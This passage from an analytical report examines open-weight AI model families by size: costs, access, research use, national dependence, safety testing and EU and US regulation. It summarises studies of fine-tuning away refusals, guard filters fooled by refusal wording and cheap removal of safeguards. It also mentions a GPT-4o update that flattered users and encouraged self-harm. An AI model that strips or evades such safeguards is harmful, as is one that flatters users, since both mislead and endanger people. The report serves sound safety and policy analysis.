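Ordinary users don't have to settle for smaller, weaker models, because they can pay a hosting company to use a very large open model and be charged by the token. Solaiman and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3's early-2025 price as $1.10 per million tokens of output. At that price, generating 10,000 tokens a day would cost about 33 cents a month, plus a smaller charge for the text the model reads. Buying the chips to run the same model would have cost a quarter of a million dollars.

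Prices have since moved in both directions. According to Mozilla, the lowest price for a GPT-4-level model fell about 60-fold in 45 months. But on 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold, the first list-price increase Mozilla has recorded for an open model. Even if the $1.10 rate had risen 4.6-fold, the person in the example would pay only about $1.50 a month.

For this person, a graphics card makes no financial sense. The cheapest Nvidia RTX 5090 in the United States cost more than $5,000 in September 2026, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). That would buy this person more than 250 years of output tokens at the higher rate. A card could make sense for a company that generates 50 million tokens a day. The company would spend $5,000 in about three months at the old rate and in three weeks at the higher one,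 and a single card can generate that many tokens a day with a small model and suitable software. The small model would be less capable, but that may not matter for a narrow task.

Unlike a local model, a hosted model requires an internet connection and a means of payment, and the user's text goes to somebody else's computer. It also depends on a developer having released the weights of a large model. Where those conditions hold, a cheap hosted flagship probably does more for an ordinary user than a small model on a laptop.

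### People who had no AI tools

More than 80 particle physicists wrote in October 2026 that virtually everyone with an internet connection has access to some form of chatbot (Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community*). Solaiman and colleagues note that most popular models are free to use up to a limit. A small local model therefore makes the most difference to people with no connection, an unreliable one or one they cannot afford to use much.

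These people need a device with enough memory, and memory has become much more expensive. The market researcher IDC forecasts that phones will cost 28.7% more on average in 2026 than they did in 2025, and that prices will go up by a further 16.5% the year after (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). It also expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, two thirds fewer than the 533 million shipped in 2025.

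The decline is steepest in poorer regions. In May, IDC (2026) forecast that 2026 phone shipments would fall 23% in the Middle East and Africa but only 6.3% in North America, where most buyers choose expensive models. Gartner (2026) expected buyers of basic phones to leave the market five times as fast as buyers of premium ones. It also predicted that new computers costing less than $500 would disappear by 2028.

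Prices of parts have risen even faster than those of finished devices. A shop manager in Hong Kong told the news agency AFP that 16 GB of computer memory, which used to cost HK$300 to HK$400, now cost HK$1,500 (*AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026)). Worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, rose by 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments grew by about 4%. The 369% is a rise in revenue, although the headline of TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* presents it as a rise in price. The revenue and shipment figures imply that sellers earned about 4.5 times as much per unit, partly, perhaps, because they sold more of the expensive memory that AI chips use.

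AI is the main cause of the memory shortage. IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the available memory capacity. The data centres that make hosted models cheap are therefore raising the price of machines that can run local ones. Gangwar reports that IDC does not expect the shortage to ease before the second half of 2028.

Small sizes matter more in these conditions. A cheap phone with 4 GB of memory, half of it free, could hold a model of about 3 billion parameters at 4 bits, so Qwen3.5-2B would fit but Qwen3.5-4B would not. People can also keep their existing phones and install better models of the same size as they come out. Small models narrow the gap between these people and those who already have AI, but the shortage reduces the number who can benefit. The models that fit also lose the most performance in languages with little training text, which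 many of these users speak.

### Companies that build products

Developers use open models more widely than closed ones but are less likely to run them in finished products. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But only 51% of open-model users ran them in a finished product or service, compared with 63% of closed-model users.

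The 12-point gap is smaller across all the developers surveyed, because more of them use open models (79%) than closed ones (71%). About 40% of the whole sample run an open model in production (51% of the 79%), and about 45% run a closed one (63% of the 71%).

The gap between closed and open models also comes mostly from large companies. Among professional developers, the production rate for closed models rises from 54% at businesses with 2 to 50 employees to 73% at those with more than 1,000. For open models, it stays between 53% and 57% across all company sizes. Small businesses are therefore about as likely to put an open model into production as a closed one, while at the largest companies the rate for open models is at least 16 points lower.

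SlashData concludes that money is not the obstacle, because large enterprises have more of it and still do no better with open models. Mozilla's table of the difficulties that developers reported seems to contradict this:

| Difficulty with open models | Share of developers who named it |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or compute costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance concerns | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
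| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |

Compute cost is the most common complaint about open models, but Mozilla found that developers who had given up on them mentioned it about as often as those who still used them. The two groups differed more on operational problems such as deployment and maintenance, so cost may frustrate many companies without causing them to stop using open models. Large enterprises may also prefer closed services because they offer security certifications and guarantees about data handling.

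Only 17% of developers cited weak performance as a problem. This is encouraging for open models, but the figure may leave out developers who never tried one because they expected it to be too weak. The published results also do not separate large open models from small ones. A company that complains about compute costs may be trying to run a flagship model, and a smaller one might solve its problem.

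Open models seem to remove much of the disadvantage small firms face because they cannot build their own. The evidence is weaker for firms in the poorest countries, because the eight regions in Mozilla's table do not include Africa. A firm that finds maintenance too difficult can use an open model that someone else hosts and operates.

### Researchers

The weights are especially useful to researchers, who can study and retrain a model and archive it so that others can repeat an experiment years later.

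Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, measured how widely scientists have adopted open models by searching 21 million full-text articles for model names. Dunivin then used trained classifiers to separate models the researchers had used from those they had only mentioned, which left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The analysis concentrated on papers that used only one family of models, because researchers who compare many models will include open ones anyway.

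In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of these single-family papers used an open-weight family. The share that used GPT fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%, while Qwen alone reached 22.0%. Llama's share fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%.

The growth is concentrated in Chinese models and, to a large extent, among researchers in China. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimates these shares for 2026:

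| | Papers with a Chinese institution | Papers with no observed link to China |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight models | 37.1% | 9.2% |
| Other open-weight models | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| All open-weight models | 52.1% | 27.7% |

Dunivin concludes that scientists are not turning to open science in general. Their choice of models also reflects which ones are available, cheap and good in their language, which makes the results less useful as evidence of a commitment to openness but more relevant to access. Open models may be filling a gap in China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services. The study does not record the models' sizes or whether researchers ran them on their own machines, so it cannot show how much of this is due to small models.

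Small models also let universities study pretraining, which few of them can afford at larger sizes. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on consumer graphics cards and published the data, code and weights. They estimate that it took about $4,400 of computing to outperform Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B on average across 15 benchmarks. Their best version cost about $6,900 and came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B. By the same method, Llama 3.2 3B cost more than $1.5 million and SmolLM3-3B would cost $719,000 to reproduce, though both are larger models.

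The savings came from cheaper chips, 8-bit arithmetic, a more efficient training algorithm and careful selection and ordering of the training text. The team used 24 graphics cards for the first phase and 96 for the second, although the subtitle, *Poor Lab's Qwen2-1.5B Trained on RTX 5090 within $5090*, could suggest that one was enough. An investment firm provided computing resources. The cheaper version took 14,262 GPU hours, or more than a year and a half on one card. A single card would probably also have too little memory, because standard training of a model this size would fill all 32 GB.

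The dollar figures correspond to renting the cards at about 31 cents an hour. Buying 96 of them at September's prices would cost more than $480,000. A university that can rent cards, or borrow them as this team did, could now run pretraining experiments that used to be unaffordable. The resulting model would be comparable to small models from 2024, so it would be useful for learning how training works but would not be a substitute for a current flagship.

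Smaller open models don't meet the needs of scientists who want AI to help with difficult problems. Fleming and colleagues argue that in theoretical physics there is "no substitute for access to the best models". They acknowledge that open models are cheaper, can run locally and keep data private, and that the hardware can be used for other scientific work. But they describe current open models as qualitatively less useful for their field, with a lag commonly put at six months to a year behind the best models. They warn that theorists would be at a disadvantage if institutions forced them to rely on open models alone.

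This is expert opinion rather than a test result, and the physicists were asking the US government for resources, including access to better models. The lag they quote is longer than Epoch AI's four months, but their concern is understandable because weaker models tend to fall furthest behind on hard, open-ended problems. They also point out that even frontier subscriptions can be a substantial burden for junior researchers. If a department used an open model to save money, doctoral students without a subscription could therefore benefit, but those whose subscriptions it cancelled could be worse off.

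Fleming and colleagues suggest using benchmarks to identify tasks that do not need a frontier model. A department could then use cheap open models for routine work and spend its budget on frontier access for the rest. Small models narrow the gap for researchers who study AI. For researchers who use AI as a tool, the effect depends largely on whether the open model is an additional option or replaces a better model.

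### Countries and their suppliers

A government may be unwilling to let a foreign company process its tax records or hospital files. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical workloads. Such a country can run a capable open-weight model on its own territory without training its own, and if the model is small, a ministry can run it without building a large data centre. The European Union, Canada and India are putting public money into open AI.

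A country that moves from American APIs to Chinese open weights still depends on a few companies abroad. On OpenRouter, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight. Chinese families also account for 60.5% of the open-weight use in Dunivin's single-family papers.

A country that relies on foreign open models is less dependent than one that relies on a foreign API. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, every copy of Qwen3.5 would keep working, whereas an American company could cut off an API overnight. But the country would lose future versions, and models are improving so quickly that an old one could become a serious disadvantage within a year or two. Politics can also interfere with the supply, as US proposals to restrict Chinese models show.

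Users of open-weight models also depend on access to hardware. In his essay, Zuckerberg argues for delivering superintelligence to everyone and opposes restrictions on foreign open models, but he also supports American export controls on chips because they have slowed foreign laboratories. A country that cannot buy the chips cannot run the largest models, even if the weights are open. Small models are less affected because they run on ordinary computers.

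Switzerland avoided much of its dependence on foreign developers by training its own model, but it had public supercomputers. A poorer country could more realistically adapt a small foreign model to its own languages and keep copies of several others. It would then be more independent than if it relied on an API, but far less independent than the countries that produce frontier models.

### Everyone else and the leading laboratories

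Small open models do least to narrow the gap between the public and the companies with the best systems. Zuckerberg argues in his essay that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable" because people always want the most advanced model available. According to Epoch AI's 2025 figures, the best model that could run on a single gaming card was six to 12 months behind the most advanced systems. If two months matter as much as he believes, small open models cannot create the balance of power he wants.

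Equal access to weights would not give everyone equal capability. The essay predicts that police and other defenders will stay ahead of criminals partly because they will have more computing power and so get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". The same reasoning applies to a company with several data centres and a person with one laptop. The company can run thousands of copies of a model, let each one reason for longer and check their answers against one another.

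Large open models are a better answer to this problem. The best one was only three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in September, and hosting companies can offer it to anyone. Zuckerberg also relies mainly on hosted services. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and auction additional computing power. The auction would keep expensive chips in use, and he says it would direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But it would give the most computing power to those who can pay the most, so a student with an important question could easily be outbid by a company with a trivial one.

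None of this gives the public much influence over what the laboratories build. Someone who downloads a small model can change how that copy behaves, but has no say in whether the next flagship will be open. Zuckerberg proposes to limit his own authority by having Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. That may be a useful check, but it is corporate oversight. Seger and colleagues describe a more democratic method, in which a randomly selected group of citizens hears from experts and makes a recommendation. Meta and Anthropic have experimented with public input into decisions about AI, and Ovadya and colleagues regard those experiments as first steps.

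## What a range of sizes changes for safety testing and regulation

### GPT-2 and release by size

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes but in February 2019 published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. It worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the 1.5-billion version in November.

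Larger versions generally wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI could watch how people used one size before it released a more capable one. During those nine months, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and four outside research groups studied the model. OpenAI found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical knowledge and almost none had definite plans. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues warned that a government or a skilled criminal group would be much harder to observe.

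Meanwhile, other people were building their own versions of GPT-2. One group of students published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. OpenAI's researchers concluded that secrecy no longer worked, because they had already described the model and released smaller versions, and motivated people could reproduce the rest.

Developers of open families now seldom seem to hold back the larger sizes for this reason. They publish all the sizes together or within weeks, sometimes with the flagship first. Epoch AI found that open models lag closed ones by four months, so a competitor would probably publish something as good during a nine-month wait. Small models are also a poor guide to how people might misuse large ones, because small models are weakest at long tasks with many steps.

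Some developers instead offer a model through their own service before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives an early example from 2022, when Stability AI tried this with the image generator Stable Diffusion and the weights leaked after 12 days. Moonshot chose almost the same interval for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes staged access as useful because developers can look for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. But 12 days leaves little time for that, and a hosted trial cannot show what people will do once they can retrain the weights.

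### Whether a test of the flagship covers its siblings

Developers often test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but open-weight models need further testing because anyone can train the refusals away. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with the model (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They fine-tuned it until it refused almost nothing, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed the attacker had expert staff and a computing budget of millions of dollars.

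The researchers did this only with gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two sizes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned version did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b without putting it through the same training.

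Testing the strongest model in a family is a reasonable way to set an upper limit on what the family can do. If that model cannot reach a dangerous level after determined training, a weaker one made in the same way very probably cannot either. The argument is less secure when models in the family differ in more than size. For example, a mid-sized model that specialises in programming might be better at finding software flaws than a larger general one.

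More attackers could also fine-tune the smaller models in a family, because these need less memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning would take about 1.9 TB of memory for a 120B model and 320 GB for a 20B one. However, the worst outcome should be less severe with the 20B model.

Test results also go out of date. Wallace and colleagues judged gpt-oss partly by how much it added to what the open models of mid-2025 could already do, and found that it added little. They did not fine-tune the competing models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models. The finding supported OpenAI's decision at the time, but it does not cover a stronger future version of gpt-oss.

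Kimi K3.1 Pro came in one size, so Moonshot had only one model to test in October 2026. Outsiders will still make smaller versions by pruning and distillation, and Moonshot cannot test those in advance.

### Refusals and safety filters at different sizes

Safety test results for the largest model in a family don't put an upper limit on how often a smaller one behaves unsafely. The smaller model may be more likely to comply with a dangerous request, even if it is less able to provide useful help.

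Recent studies disagree about how much size matters for safety testing. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that models in the same family refuse and comply at similar rates across several sizes and generations, while families differ more from one another. It suggests that a developer's safety training matters more than size, and that one model can reasonably represent others in its family. However, it covered few generations per family, and its results fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07 for refusing harmless requests and 0.14 for complying with harmful ones).

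*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Among open-weight models, larger and newer ones behaved more safely, and the differences between families disappeared after the researchers accounted for size and release date. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Recognising an insult is fairly easy, whereas judging whether an instruction could hurt a patient takes medical knowledge and reasoning, which small models have less of.

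Results for safety filters are just as mixed. These are separate models that check whether a request or an answer is harmful, and developers release them in several sizes too. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested how easily the wording of a refusal could mislead a filter into passing harmful text. In three families, the smaller version was more vulnerable, by 6 to 7 percentage points on average. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that smaller filters classified prompts more accurately:

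| Filter family | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 62.4% (2B) | 54.7% (9B) |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 59.9% (1B) | 48.4% (8B) |

Both studies tested Llama Guard 3, and the 1B version did better in one and worse in the other. These results are compatible, because a filter can be more accurate overall and still be easier to fool with a particular trick. But they suggest that a filter's size is not a reliable guide to its weaknesses.

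Closed families have the same problem. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models given a narrow job would refuse unrelated requests while still accepting relevant ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 scored above 97 out of 100, while lighter models such as Gemini Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini did much worse at either refusing unrelated requests or accepting relevant ones.

A developer could therefore reserve the most expensive tests of dangerous abilities for its flagship, but it should check refusals and other behaviour at every size. These tests would still not cover the versions that other people make. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites evidence that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change. This probably happens most with small models, because they are the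 easiest to fine-tune.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could do this because the model ran on its own servers. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not delete those copies even if it stopped offering the model.

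The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that removing a model from Hugging Face would deter casual users. A determined person could still get it from someone who had kept a copy. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version, so products built on the model may keep its flaws.

Small models are harder still to withdraw. At 4 bits per parameter, Qwen3.5-2B takes about 1.2 GB and fits on a cheap memory stick, whereas Kimi K3 takes 1.56 TB. Few organisations can run K3. A government could contact many of the companies that host it, but could not find everyone who has a 2B model on their phone.

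Open-weight releases cannot be undone, and this matters more because open models keep improving. A House Homeland Security Committee report on Chinese open-weight models (2026) gives an example from cybersecurity. An American developer had judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release. Five months later, in September 2026, an American company reported that a new open-weight model from Z.ai was about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete software exploits.

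The ability will later spread to cheaper machines. Epoch AI estimated that the best models a single gaming card can run are six to 12 months behind the best models of any kind. If cyber skills followed the same pattern, a gaming card could run a model comparable to Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. That is probably too early, because such attacks involve long tasks and small models do worst at those, but a delay of another year or two would not stop the spread.

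While a dangerous ability exists only in closed models, software companies can use those models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. A government that sees a new risk in the most advanced models also has some warning before models that pose the same risk can run on servers that anyone can rent, and more before they can run on home computers.

Developers often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing models, is small. This is a fair test of one release, but Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases can add up. If each of ten successive models raised the risk by 5% over the one before, every developer could call its contribution minor, but the total risk would rise by 63%.

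### Moonshot's attempt to remove a skill

Moonshot tried to make an open model less useful to attackers before publishing it. It announced this amid growing fears about AI-powered hacking (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Reuters). According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks. It wanted to reduce the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws without harming its general programming ability.

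Constantin reported that K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's own test fell from 90.5% to 81% with the precautions, which means it failed twice as often. It was still far more capable than Kimi K3. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would raise the absolute limit of cyber ability, which makes sense only if it was comparing K3.1 Pro with other companies' models rather than its own previous one.

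The timing of the filtering may have limited its effect. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the filtering could not have removed anything K3 had already learned in pretraining. Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is difficult to remove afterwards.

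Evidence from biology suggests that filtering training data can work when it starts early and covers a whole field. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous topics. One method used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training.

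OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It roughly halved the text from several biology collections in the model's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as its general ability would predict. This is not strong evidence against filtering, because halving the text is a much weaker measure than removing it.

Cybersecurity may be harder to filter than biology, since someone who learns to find a flaw in order to fix it also learns how to attack it. Moonshot argues that open models can help organisations check their own software. The 81% figure is also only for the model as Moonshot released it. An attacker could try to teach it the missing skills, and only a test like OpenAI's would indicate how well that would work.

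Filtering suits a model family because a developer can filter the training text once and use it for every size. Casper and colleagues caution that larger models might need more thorough filtering, because it is unclear how much they can learn from the small amount of text that the filter misses.

### How the EU AI Act classifies siblings

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models partly by the computation used to train them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two thresholds. A model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Above 10^25, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risks, and its provider must also evaluate and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

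With the formula for training computation from earlier, members of one family can fall on different sides of a threshold:

| Model | Training operations | Class by computation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed 3.8B model in the guidelines | 7.5 × 10^22 | below both thresholds |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3 × 10^23 | general-purpose |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | general-purpose |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | general-purpose |
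| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | presumed systemic risk |

Llama 3.1 405B is in a different class from the other models in its family, whereas all eight Qwen3 models are in the same class. The first two rows also show that parameter count is a poor guide to a model's class. The 0.6B model is above the lower threshold and the 3.8B model is below it, because Alibaba trained the 0.6B model on about 11 times as much text.

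A provider whose model crosses the 10^25 threshold can still argue that it lacks the abilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The EU's Court of Justice could also overrule the guidelines, which are only the Commission's reading of the law.

The method used to make a small model can matter as much as its size. The Commission does not count the computation that went into training a teacher for distillation. It does count the computation behind any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model. Suppose that Meta wanted to make a new 8B model with the help of Llama 3.1 405B:

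| Method | What counts towards 10^25 | Probable class |
|---|---|---|
| Distil the 405B model into new weights | training the 8B model, plus running the teacher to write private training text | general-purpose |
| Prune the 405B model down to 8B | all of the above that applies, plus the 3.8 × 10^25 operations behind the original weights | presumed systemic risk |

The two 8B models might be almost equally capable, but only the pruned one would be presumed to pose systemic risk. Meta could contest that presumption and would have a good case. The Commission also treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run, including quantized versions, as the same model. A pruned or nested version may therefore not be a separate model in law, though the guidelines do not directly cover families of sizes.

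A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. The limit scales with the original model's training computation so that the rule treats small and large models equally. For Llama 3.1 8B, a third is 2.4 × 10^23 operations, which would cost about $1.2 million at the rental price used earlier. Almost all fine-tuning costs far less.

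The House committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The Commission's threshold spares thousands of small developers from paperwork, but it measures effort rather than danger.

A more basic limitation is that the law ties systemic risk to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a level the Commission expects to rise over time. A model that runs on a single graphics card could one day match the systems that caused alarm in 2026 and still be well behind the most advanced models of its own time. The Commission might designate it anyway because of its reach, but the presumption based on computation would probably not apply to it.

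### The exemption for open models

Providers of open models are exempt from some duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. They need not prepare the technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the largest model in a family may not qualify even when the smaller ones do.

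The European Commission also sets a licence condition, which excludes licences that forbid commercial use, require extra permission above a certain number of users or charge for large-scale use. This rules out some small models. Qwen2.5-32B, under Apache 2.0, would meet the condition, but Qwen2.5-3B would not, because Alibaba restricted it to research. Llama 3.1 8B would also fail, because Meta requires extra permission above 700 million monthly users. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

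Among newer models, Muse Glimmer has a licence suitable for the exemption, while Muse Spark Open, Ergo and Kimi K3 have licence conditions that would probably disqualify them. The smaller models in a range often have looser licences, so the exemption mostly helps people who build on those models.

### What the US House report would mean for small models

The United States has no comparable classes, and the proposals in Congress distinguish models by where they come from. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. The chairmen compare Chinese open-weight models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American phone networks bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later paid $5 billion to remove it.

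*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main recommendations, which are not yet law. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an American programme for open-weight models, systematic evaluations of Chinese ones, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list what a product contains.

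The proposals in Smalley's summary make no exception for small models. A contractor that used a 4B Qwen model to sort documents on a laptop would presumably fall under the same ban as one that used Kimi K3 on a server, although the security risks are very different. A small model running offline cannot send data anywhere by itself, but it could still contain hidden flaws or biases, which also concern the committee.

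A ban would also be hardest to enforce for small models. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so company accounts reveal little about who uses the models. DoorDash counted 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. A 2B model might cost too little to run to appear on such a list.

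It can be unclear whether an adapted model counts as Chinese. Most new derivatives on Hugging Face are based on Qwen, and many have new names. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of its distilled models from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A bill of materials would have to record both the original weights and the source of the later training text, and a small company that downloaded the model from a third party might know neither.

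Replacing a small model should usually be easier than removing a phone mast. DoorDash estimated that one model would take six months to replace, but that model was part of a larger system. The committee's complaint that the United States lacks a competitive alternative is also weaker for small models, because companies can choose Gemma 4, gpt-oss-20b or Muse Glimmer. A ban would be harder on companies that need a size, language or speed that Qwen offers and the American families don't.

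### What safety researchers gain

Open families also make safety research easier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this among the benefits of open-weight models, along with spreading power more widely. A range of sizes lets researchers check whether a finding depends on scale.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, is a set of tools that break down a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. It covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so a researcher who finds a feature linked to flattery in the 1B model can look for a similar one in the 27B model. If the feature appears at every size, it is more likely to exist in larger models too.

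Small models also make it affordable to try many ideas. The same experiments would cost far more on a trillion-parameter model, but researchers eventually have to repeat the successful ones on a large model to see whether they still work. Large open models let researchers outside the companies that build them do this. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.
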